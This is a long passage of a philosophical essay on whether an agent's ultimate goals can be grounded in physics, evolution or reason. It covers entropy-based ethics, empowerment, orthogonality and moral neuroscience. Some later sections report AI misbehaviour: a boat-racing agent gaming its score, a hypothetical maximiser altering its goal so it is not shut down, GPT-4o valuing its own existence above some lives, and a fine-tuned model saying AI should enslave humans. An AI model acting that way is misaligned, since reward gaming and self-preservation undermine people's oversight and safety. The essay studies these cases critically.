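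Suppose 3,000 joules of heat pass from a stove at 500 kelvin to a kitchen at 300 kelvin. The stove loses 3,000 ÷ 500 = 6 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the kitchen gains 3,000 ÷ 300 = 10, so the total rises by 4. Some of that heat could have driven an engine, but once it has spread through the kitchen it can do much less work. Physicists call the energy available for work free energy.

In 1912 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald made this the basis of a rule of conduct, the "energetic imperative", which was to put energy to use rather than waste it. Vidal and Delahaye cite him as a source for thermoethics, whose main principle is to make the most of free energy and avoid unnecessary waste and disorder. This is sensible advice, but it can't supply an ultimate goal by itself. A cook who heats soup and an arsonist who heats a warehouse both use energy, and we can't say which of them wastes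 it without knowing what the energy is for.

Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, offers a principle that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. He wanted rules for meetings between intelligent species from different planets, and he thought earlier proposals based on Kant wrongly assumed that no minds could be of a higher order than human ones. His Principal Thermoethic tells all living beings to act so as to minimise the total entropy of the universe, or to maximise its opposite, which he calls negentropy. He derives three duties from this, in order of priority:

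1. Do not destroy.
2. Preserve, if you can do so without destroying.
3. Create, if you can do so without harm and can preserve what you create.

Some of the more specific rules, such as keeping agreements and compensating those you damage, would suit almost anyone, but others are stranger. Under the Rule of Submission, a species should willingly submit to what a more negentropic species does to it if the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. Another rule permits a species to commit suicide if the universe as a whole gains enough order from it.

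Freitas could say that our dislike of submission is an evolved reaction of the kind a universal ethics should ignore. The physics is a more serious problem for him. He calls living things "anti-entropic", but they keep themselves in order only by increasing disorder elsewhere. Heylighen describes organisms as systems that must take in low-entropy resources and put out high-entropy waste. When a woman eats lunch and her body heat warms the room, her body stays organised, but total entropy rises.

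The total entropy of the universe cannot be reduced, so an agent with Freitas's goal could at most slow its increase. Stars produce enormous amounts of entropy, so the agent might want to put them out if doing so produced less entropy than it prevented. It would also tend to prefer a frozen planet to a forested one, because forests speed up the conversion of sunlight into heat.

Freitas seems to want complexity and information rather than low entropy itself. A flawless diamond near absolute zero has almost no entropy, but it is just one pattern repeated, so he needs a separate measure of complexity, such as the one Vidal and Delahaye use, and a reason to value what it measures.

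Some supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to develop faster, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) take the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation" to show that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They think this explains why life reproduces, why intelligence evolved and why markets grow. They aim to follow "the will of the universe" and speed the process up.

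An agent that wanted only to produce as much entropy as possible, as soon as possible, would be destructive. It would burn a library, for example, because fire turns the free energy there into entropy much faster than readers do. Given more power, the agent would probably throw everything into black holes, which physicists think have far more entropy than the same matter in ordinary form. Supporters could answer that they care about the long run, and that a growing civilisation can reach fuel that a fire would not. But civilisation would then be only a means of producing entropy, and the agent would abandon it once it found a better one.

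In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord first replace free energy with "entropy" and then, when they state their aim, with "utility", which is a very different goal. They also want to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe and carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars, perhaps in machines. Many people would find those goals attractive, but consciousness isn't part of the laws of thermodynamics.

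### Keeping the future open

An ordinary entropic force pushes a system towards conditions that more microscopic arrangements can produce. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a version that counts possible futures instead of present arrangements. They define the causal path entropy of a present state X as

S_c(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

where the integral covers every path the system could take from X over a period of length τ. It is large when many different paths are about equally likely. The force then pushes the system in whichever direction increases this entropy fastest:

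F = T_c ∇S_c

The number T_c sets how strong the force is.

A token on a row of five squares illustrates the idea. Each turn it must move one square left or right, and it can't leave the row. Over two turns, it can follow four different paths from the middle square, three from a square next to the middle, and two from an end. If all the paths from a given square are equally likely, the entropies for these three starting positions are 2 bits, about 1.58 bits and 1 bit, respectively. A token next to the middle would therefore be pushed towards the middle.

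In computer simulations, Wissner-Gross and Freer found that a particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, since from there the pole could easily fall into many other positions. In a third simulation, a large disc that couldn't fit into a tube knocked a small disc into it, which freed another small disc trapped inside. In a fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled on the two ends of a string together and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare the last two results to tests of tool use and cooperation in animals.

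The results are striking because nobody gave the discs a goal that mentioned tools or cooperation. But Wissner-Gross and Freer designed the puzzles so that releasing the object opened up many new paths, and they chose the weights and starting positions in the string puzzle so that only well-timed pulling would work. The force also doesn't act on ordinary discs, because the simulation had to calculate possible futures and push the discs accordingly.

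Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, an article based on an interview with Wissner-Gross, describes the theory that intelligence comes from an effort to preserve one's future freedom of action. The drawback of making this an ultimate goal is that a path counts the same whether or not anyone would want to follow it. A student who could become a doctor, a pilot or a violinist has more futures open to her than one who has started medical school. If the first student cared only about keeping her options open, wanting to be a doctor would never give her a reason to choose medicine.

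The goal also disappears if the system and its surroundings are completely deterministic, because only one path is then actually possible and the force is zero. An agent that learned it lived in such a world could instead count the paths that seem possible given what it knows, but the quantity would then depend on the agent's ignorance.

### Empowerment on a small grid

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a related quantity that counts only the differences an agent can make and notice. Let A be a sequence of n actions and S what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The agent's empowerment is

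E = max I(A; S)

where I(A; S) is the average amount of information, in bits, that the sensor reading gives about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call this the capacity of a communication channel, and here the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its own later observations.

If an agent's actions have deterministic effects, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings it can bring about. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv consider an agent on an endless grid that can see its own position and, at each step, can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it starts.

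Walls make some places better than others. In a closed room of three squares by three, the same agent has these options:

| Starting square | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 squares, 2.00 bits | 7 squares, 2.81 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 6 squares, 2.58 bits | 9 squares, 3.17 bits |

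An agent that looks one or two steps ahead will go to the centre, but one that looks four steps ahead can reach every square from anywhere, so it has no reason to move. *Empowerment*, a later survey (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that could do anything would find every situation equally good. Someone has to limit how far the agent looks ahead. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses five steps for an agent in a grid of four rooms, which lets the agent consider entering other rooms without making the calculation too long.

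The choice of sensors matters even more. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the endless grid. When the agent could both push and see the box, its empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far away to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because there it could produce different combinations of its own position and the box's. When it could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent had the same effect on the world in both cases, but it had a reason to approach the box only when it could see it.

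*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including a "sensor" in the mathematics that selects which parts of the future the agent tries to control. If a designer gives the agent a sensor for bank balances, it will try to gain control over bank balances. If she gives it a sensor for children's heights, the same formula will make it try to gain the ability to make children taller or shorter.

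Agents that maximise empowerment behave in some ways like animals. If an agent can no longer affect anything once it is dead, its empowerment falls to zero, so it will avoid predators. Klyubin and colleagues meant empowerment to help explain how animals survive. They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a substitute for evolutionary fitness that an animal could estimate during its life. They point out that people say it is better to own a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open.

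Empowerment is useful because an agent may later want something it makes possible. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a measure of possibility rather than actual reward. An agent with empowerment as its ultimate goal would accumulate options without ever using them for anything else. It would also have a reason to take control away from others, since Salge and colleagues report that in some shared environments one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it.

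### Reproduction on purpose

An agent that adopted reproduction as its ultimate goal could try to have as many descendants as possible by some distant date. This is different from having as many children as possible. A woman will have six grandchildren if she raises six children who each have one child, but eight if she raises two who each have four.

A man whose ultimate goal was to have as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him. He would care about his children's happiness only as far as it affected how many children they had. He would also have to decide what counts as a descendant. If copying his genes is enough, he could fill tanks with bacteria that carry them, and a few tanks would hold more copies than any number of children he could have. If only people count, he needs a reason to exclude the bacteria, and caring about people would be a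 different goal.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that evolution may eventually produce agents who want descendants for their own sake. Hanson, in *On Evolved Values*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Selection favours creatures that do whatever gives them more descendants in the long run.
2. Humans do this through a "big mess of opaque habits and desires" that they poorly understand.
3. In varied and changing conditions, a creature would do better if it knew what it was trying to achieve and could work out how.
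4. So with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants.

He expects this to hold for both biological and artificial descendants, in any kind of society. For example, if a government controls who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at winning its approval. He calls the prediction one of the most disturbing he knows.

Contraception gives some support to the third step. Where people can have sex without having children, those who want children for their own sake have a reproductive advantage. But an explicit goal only helps an agent that can predict what will serve it. Someone trying to maximise her descendants in a thousand years would have to guess at wars, climates and inventions, and might end up with fewer than someone who loves babies and has no such goal. Hanson's conclusion is more plausible for agents that are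 much better at prediction than people are.

Hanson admits that a strong government covering the whole civilisation could almost stop evolution. He thinks this would risk a slow decay and would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had gone on evolving. He also accepts that reproduction and some other set of values may be able to coexist under stable conditions, though those conditions might be hard to maintain. If he is right, valuing descendants will be common, and it would be a clear case of a goal with an evolutionary origin, even though it refers to no human feeling.

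### Grue and the longer corridor

A goal can leave out human feelings and still depend on a human way of sorting things. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much can depend on such sorting, using the invented word "grue". The definition involves an arbitrary date. If we set the date at the start of 2050, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before then, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims disagree about emeralds first examined after 2049.

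The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't by itself make the word artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green". To them, it would mean grue for things examined before 2050 and bleen for everything else.

The same problem arises for goals. Call something a "cliplet" if it is a paperclip made before 2050 or an iron cube made later. An engineer who trains an agent on a million paperclips before 2050 has also trained it on a million cliplets, so the examples don't determine whether it will make paperclips or iron cubes after that. She expects it to keep making paperclips because that seems the simpler goal, but what seems simple depends on the concepts one starts with. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have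 used successfully in past predictions. That is reasonable advice for humans, but it makes the choice depend on the history of human language.

A goal about diamonds depends less on evolved human motives than a goal about paperclips. Chemists descended from lions would need a concept much like "carbon" to predict what burns, while only creatures with paper and offices need "paperclip". Any agent, whatever it wants, has a reason to prefer concepts that help it predict. But as its predictions improve, it may also find that the concepts in its goal were mistaken.

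de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. His first example is an agent with the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Then it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined basic objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The agent hasn't failed to reach its goal, but it no longer knows what reaching it would be.

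De Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate a goal from an agent's old model of the world into its new one. In one example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The method matches each new square to one or more old ones so that the two models' predictions of the agent's movements and observations agree as closely as possible. The agent then values each new square according to the old squares it matches.

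He ran a search from random starting points ten times and reported the best match. Applying the same match to a different goal shows how much is left open:

| Square in the new corridor | Old square it matches | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
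| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For an agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end of the corridor, the method gives the answer most people would expect. But an agent that wanted to stand on the second square would now value the middle square half as much as the second. One could instead say that only the new second square counts, or that the agent should stand a third of the way along, and nothing about the corridor determines which answer is right. De Blanc checks his answer against human intuitions, and he describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

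One way to avoid the problem is to define a goal by the agent's own observations, which stay the same when its theory changes. Information gain and empowerment both do this. But a diamond-maker's goal would then be to *see* diamonds, and a photograph in front of its camera might satisfy that goal. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers usually care about changes in the world, not the agent's signals.

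People face such crises too. Crisp is tempted to believe that there is no lasting self, and an egoist who came to believe this would have to decide what looking after herself now means.

### From a tendency to a recommendation

Even if every agent could define a quantity in the same way, making it a goal would still require a reason. Freitas and the effective accelerationists both start from the second law of thermodynamics. Freitas concludes that living things should resist the growth of entropy, while the accelerationists conclude that we should help life turn free energy into entropy faster. These conclusions conflict, and the law supports neither, because it describes what happens to entropy whatever anyone decides to do about it.

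A reader commenting on the essay by Beff Jezos and bayeslord imagines a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. The doctor explains that the universe intends her body to feed newer living things, and describes the nitrogen cycle. His science may be accurate, but it doesn't give him a reason to let her die, just as gravity doesn't give anyone a reason to push people off roofs.

Appealing to a universal tendency also leads to a dilemma. If the universe will produce larger and smarter civilisations whatever people do, people don't need to help. If it may not, those civilisations are only one possible future, and someone has to explain why it is better than the others. Jezos and bayeslord do say that intelligence brings great benefits, which is a much better reason than the will of the universe, but it relies on a judgement about what counts as a benefit.

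The physics is uncertain as well. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the idea at the core of e/acc as a simple principle that favours ever more complex and intelligent life. A related principle holds that systems maximise their production of entropy. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that attempts to derive it from basic physics had so far failed. A successful derivation would make the predictions more reliable, but it wouldn't show what anyone should do.

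Goals that reduce their holders' numbers tend to disappear, which makes natural selection a more tempting guide. The forum post *Evaluating terminal values* proposes survival under selection as the only objective way to judge ultimate goals. One reply notes that what selection favours depends on the environment, as white fur helps in the tundra but not in the jungle. The post also acknowledges that its judgement comes from a feeling of not wanting to be invested in goals that will probably die out. Hanson similarly warns that people who ignore reproduction will have less influence on the future. These warnings matter to someone who wants her values to last, but a nun who has chosen to have no children can accept them and keep her goals.

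A more complicated quantity might need no further defence if it matched everything people care about, but Heylighen thinks no single utility function could do this, because the mechanisms behind an organism's values evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different situations. This doesn't rule out an extremely long formula with a separate clause for each situation. But anyone who wrote one would have to check each clause against what people want, so the formula would describe evolved motives in mathematical notation.

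A paperclip maximiser can go on making paperclips without a reason for wanting them or a belief that they are worth having.

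## What moves an agent to pursue a goal

People can believe that something is worth doing without being moved to do it. A man can sincerely believe that he should give money to famine relief, have the money to spare, and still spend it on a new television. An agent without evolved drives might always be like this, understanding universal benevolence perfectly but never doing anything for anyone.

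### Hume and Nagel on desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought people use reason to learn how ideas are related, as in mathematics, and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the total wouldn't move him to pay if he didn't care about his debts. Knowing that a road leads to York likewise moves only someone who wants to go there. People can therefore use reason to work out how to get what they want, but reason alone can't make them want it. Hume added that a desire isn't true or false, so reason can't show it to be mistaken unless it rests on a false belief.

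One objection to Hume's theory is that people often do what they think is right without feeling any desire to do it. Hume answered that some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. This makes his theory hard to refute, because whenever someone acts on a judgement, a follower of Hume can say that a calm desire was present.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to this view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepted that people who act on purpose want to do what they are doing, but he denied that the desire always comes first. Hunger just happens to a person. But a woman who finds her fridge empty after a large dinner can still want to go shopping. She sees that she will need breakfast, and recognising this reason produces the desire. Nagel thought that another person's pain can move people in the same way, once they see themselves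 as one person among others who are equally real.

A follower of Hume will say that the woman already had a general desire for her own future comfort. Nagel would answer that the only evidence for this desire is that she went shopping, which his own theory explains equally well.

Nagel and Hume disagree about what an agent without evolved drives could do, but neither view makes evolved motives necessary for action. If Nagel is right, such an agent could come to care about strangers just by understanding that it has a reason to help them. If Hume is right, it would need a desire to begin with, but nothing in his argument requires natural selection to have supplied that desire, so an engineer could perhaps supply it instead.

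### Reasoning well and choosing badly

Brain damage sometimes impairs a person's choices without impairing their reasoning. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, an accountant who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. He still did very well on intelligence tests, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus, seating plans and atmosphere and still not decide where to eat.

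The patient EVR seems to support Hume, since EVR had plenty of reasons and they didn't settle what he did. But he also had desires, and a follower of Nagel could say that the damage stopped him from recognising which reasons mattered most. His case is also limited evidence, because he was only one patient and his injury was large.

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that normal social emotions depend on. The patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143, and people with such damage generally still know the moral rules of their society. But when the six saw pictures of disasters or mutilated bodies, their skin didn't show the usual signs of emotion. Five of them had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment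 and guilt.

The researchers compared these patients with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone answered yes-or-no questions about 50 imaginary situations. Eighteen had nothing to do with morality, and 11 involved a moral choice with little emotional force, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 involved more upsetting actions, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

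The groups gave similar answers except in the upsetting cases. In eight of those, nearly all the healthy people gave the same answer, and so did the patients. For instance, all six patients rejected abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it. The other 13 cases involved a terrible act with a large benefit, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. Here the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy people. If a healthy person had a 50 per cent chance of saying yes, a patient would have a chance of about 82 per cent. With so few patients, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

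Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as "save more lives" and "don't hurt people". Both rules count against abandoning the baby in one case, but they conflict over smothering the baby in the other, and the patients felt less of the horror that makes most people refuse to do it.

Other evidence suggests that people are unlikely to become impartial calculators once emotion is out of the way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Patients with this kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, although accepting would leave them better off. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the game involves real money, while nobody knows what the patients would do in a real moral emergency. According to *Comparing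 and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, such patients also judge actions mainly by their results and pay too little attention to whether someone meant to cause harm.

### The value of a stranger's life

Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene (2010) looked at similar judgements in people without brain damage. They asked volunteers in a brain scanner whether it was acceptable to let one person die to save a larger group. They varied the size of the group and its members' chance of dying without help. If 20 people each have a 50 per cent chance of dying, a rescue saves 10 lives on average. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with this expected number of lives saved. The same region is active when people weigh up money and other rewards for themselves, which suggests that people weigh the number of lives saved partly with brain circuits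 that also handle ordinary wants.

Researchers still disagree about what the ventromedial prefrontal cortex contributes. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, call its precise function "underspecified". They discuss a later theory by Shenhav and Greene, in which the region combines different considerations into one overall judgement.

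People who give a kidney to a stranger are a better test of what moves someone to act impartially, because they make a real sacrifice. *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (Marsh, Stoycos and colleagues, 2014) compared 19 such donors with people who had not donated. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. People with stronger responses were also better at recognising fear. Earlier research had found the reverse pattern in psychopaths.

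In a later study, researchers scanned donors while they waited for and felt pain, and while they watched a stranger do the same. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* reports that donors' brain activity when a stranger was about to be hurt was unusually similar to when they were about to be hurt themselves. Their responses to a stranger's actual pain also differed from other people's at first, but the difference disappeared after the researchers asked everyone to empathise. Perhaps many people can respond as donors do but usually don't.

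Psychologists measure how quickly generosity declines with "social discounting". People imagine a list of those they know, with the closest at number 1, and decide how much they would give up for the person at number N. In a common version of the model, the value of a benefit A to that person is

V = A ÷ (1 + kN)

where a larger k means a steeper decline. With k = 0.05, someone values a benefit to the closest person at 95 per cent of the same benefit to herself, but a benefit to the hundredth person at only 17 per cent. With k = 0.005, the figure for the hundredth person rises to 67 per cent. Universal benevolence requires k to be zero.

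In *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023) conclude that donors are generous because their brains assign a higher value to other people's welfare. Training in a meditation that cultivates kindness didn't make participants more generous, but it made the choices feel harder. A larger study, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, compared 554 people, including 347 altruists, 27 of whom had won medals for risking their lives in rescues. Unselfish traits and an unusual concern for distant people distinguished the altruists from the others.

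The kidney donors and the patients with brain damage complicate the claim that impartial morality comes from cool reasoning. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) gave questionnaires to 61 donors and 58 similar people who had not donated. The donors agreed more strongly that people should help others impartially, but they were no more willing to harm one person for the sake of several, which utilitarianism also recommends. The patients with reduced empathy were more willing to accept that harm. If emotion were mainly an obstacle to impartial concern, one might have expected the donors to have blunted emotions, but they seem unusually sensitive to other people's fear.

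Reasoning can still matter. According to *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of children who become vegetarian, extraordinary altruists cite motives ranging from religious faith to explicit utilitarian arguments. The American investor Zell Kravinsky, who gave a kidney to a stranger in 2003, put his risk of dying from the operation at 1 in 4,000. He reasoned that refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times the stranger's. Nagel could say this thought gave him the desire to donate, while Hume could say it only showed him how to act on a concern he already had.

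### What a brain scan can't justify

Brain scans can't settle this dispute, because both philosophers expect some brain activity to connect a judgement with an action. Scans might show that caring about strangers involves the same circuits as wanting lunch, but Nagel never claimed that motivated desires use different circuits. The studies of donors also compare people who had already decided to give, so they don't show whether a responsive amygdala caused the decision.

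These studies do give some evidence about where impartial concern comes from. Psychology in Action's *The Neuroscience of Altruism* suggests that organ donors' sensitivity to fear may come from ancient circuits for looking after vulnerable young. If so, natural selection favoured what moves these donors, even though it didn't favour giving organs to strangers. This evolutionary explanation is still a guess, because scans of living people can't show why a circuit spread among their ancestors.

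The studies also don't show whether donors are right. If an injury took away a climber's fear of heights and she began to walk along cliff edges, this would show that fear had kept her away from the edges, but not that they were safe. Similarly, the patients' answers show that emotion influences most people's refusal to smother a baby, but not whether the refusal is a mistake. Debunking arguments try to show that the emotion is unreliable in such cases, but that requires a view about what reliable moral judgement would be.

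### Any goal, any level of intelligence

Natural selection influenced the brains of everyone in these studies. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom points out that even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its reputation, because it would have evolved too. An artificial agent, which did not evolve, need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

This is part of Bostrom's case for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any ultimate goal. He allows exceptions, such as a very simple mind that couldn't store a complicated goal, or an agent that badly wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, and doesn't imply that engineers know how to give an agent the goal they choose.

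Hume's theory would support the orthogonality thesis, because an agent's beliefs wouldn't create new desires, however much it learned. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. An agent might learn something that was motivating in itself and still have a stronger desire that overrode it. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would move it, or its mind might be so strange that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

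His definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to accept. He defines it as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and leaves open whether an agent with this skill is fully rational. A philosopher who thinks reason requires valuing humanity could therefore accept the thesis and call the paperclip maximiser clever but irrational. The thesis means that a clever agent might ignore the conclusions of arguments that derive ends from agency, but it doesn't refute those arguments.

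*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) divides the orthogonality thesis into a strong and a weak form. Under the strong form, almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak form requires only that almost any such combination be possible in at least one environment.

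They argue against the strong form by describing an agent with a reason to change its own goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if people left it running, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that they will. If it rewrote its goal to care about its programmers as well, it would make only 600 tonnes if left running, but programmers who could see that the change was real might be 90 per cent likely to leave it running. Its expected output would then be 540 tonnes instead of 100, so the agent should change its goal even by its original standard.

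The agent needs some intelligence to see this, so its goal and its intelligence are no longer independent. Miller and colleagues think that an agent far stronger than all others would have no such reason to change, while one with a few powerful rivals would probably adjust its goal somewhat. If many equally powerful agents had to struggle to survive, they might all end up with almost the same goal, suited to dealing with each other. Hanson's prediction that evolution will produce agents who value descendants involves a similar pressure.

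None of these agents discovers that a different goal is better. The paperclip maximiser in the example becomes considerate because consideration produces paperclips, and it would have become cruel if cruelty had produced more. The argument therefore does not refute the weak form of the thesis, and it does not support the hope that intelligence by itself leads agents to worthwhile goals.

### Heylighen's objection

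Heylighen's more ambitious objection, in his August 2026 paper on the origin of values, is that knowledge and values evolved together and that real intelligence needs values to direct its attention. An animal notices the predator and ignores the pebbles without first describing everything around it and then asking what is good, because its perception already favours what matters to its survival.

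Heylighen supports this with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and possibilities are relevant to a decision. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen assumes that a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than any computer could examine. An agent in the real world would have far more possibilities to consider. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, for example, it would have to think about termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. Heylighen concludes that an agent that judged everything by a single goal could never act intelligently in such a world.

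Computers have played superb chess without examining all those sequences. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that received the rules of chess but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. It used the results to estimate which positions were likely to lead to a win and which moves were worth considering. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

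AlphaZero supports one part of Heylighen's argument, because it needed something to direct its search. But it used an estimate of its chance of winning, which it had learned by pursuing that one goal, and it did not need evolved values to protect its king. Its designers could have used the same method for a version of chess where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, and the program would have learned to focus its search on quite different moves. An agent can apparently learn what is relevant to a goal by pursuing it.

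An agent can also pursue a goal that makes little sense to people. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to get as many points as possible in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire as it went. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Heylighen would treat the score as a badly chosen measure of success, which it was, but the agent still became skilled at increasing it.

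Games have fixed rules and clear scores, so these examples don't show that an agent with a single goal could cope with the whole world. Heylighen accepts that computers do well on such well-structured problems. He may also be right that a mind with many competing values is more adaptable than one with a single obsession. That would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which allows some goals to be harder than others to combine with intelligence. The thesis also allows complicated goals, including the many values of an organism quite unlike a human.

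Heylighen himself warns that if AI systems had to reproduce independently, selection could give them values that suit their own history and conflict with human ones. His argument shows that intelligence may need some values, but not that those values have to resemble ours.

He also denies that present AI systems have values of their own in the way that organisms do. A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies, whereas a chatbot without electricity stops running. He thinks a chatbot gets its goals from its users and "acquired preferences" from its training. This may be a good reason to doubt that it feels anything, but it is a weaker reason to deny that a goal can move it, because people's most basic goals also came from a process they didn't choose.

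### Why language models are an impure test

A language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, learns by predicting the next words in enormous amounts of text. It can discuss suffering, truth or the second law of thermodynamics, but it has never been hungry or had children, so it might seem ideal for finding out what an agent without evolved drives would want.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of such models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving someone's life, and then looked for a set of values that would explain its choices. Their method gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model chooses A over B is then

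P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets. If A's average value is 1 point higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models made more consistent choices, and this kind of formula described those choices better. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own existence above the lives of some people.

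These results show that a system without a body can have fairly stable preferences, at least about imaginary choices. But they don't show what a mind untouched by human evolution would want, because the models learned from what humans wrote. People often write about wanting to stay alive, so a model could learn to favour its own survival without any drive to survive. Developers also train models to give answers that people like. And a model's forced choices may reflect associations between words more than anything that would guide its actions.

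According to Heylighen, the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to the models because they depend on human text. If you ask a model to complete "Killing innocent people is", it is likely to continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is how people write. For the same reason, he thinks there is zero probability that a model would suggest human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason,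 such as a class.

A little training on code apparently changed the model's preferences well beyond code, although it could still write fluently and answer questions. Its knowledge and values therefore seem more separable than Heylighen allows. But the hostile answers probably came from human text too, which contains many villains and stories about murderous machines.

Heylighen also cites research from 2023 and 2026 to support his view that models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning generally. But if researchers judge the models by comparing their answers with human ones, the improvement may only show that more capable models imitate people more accurately, not that intelligence leads to moral truth. Asking the models to explain their answers may not help, because, as Heylighen notes, they may invent plausible explanations.

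AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it couldn't understand the sentence "relieve suffering", let alone adopt it as a goal. Language models can make sense of the sentence because they learned from people, who do suffer. A cleaner test of whether an ultimate goal can be stated without drawing on human motives would need a system that could understand ethical questions but hadn't learned its answers from people, and it is hard to see how anyone would build one.

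### Choosing values for an AI

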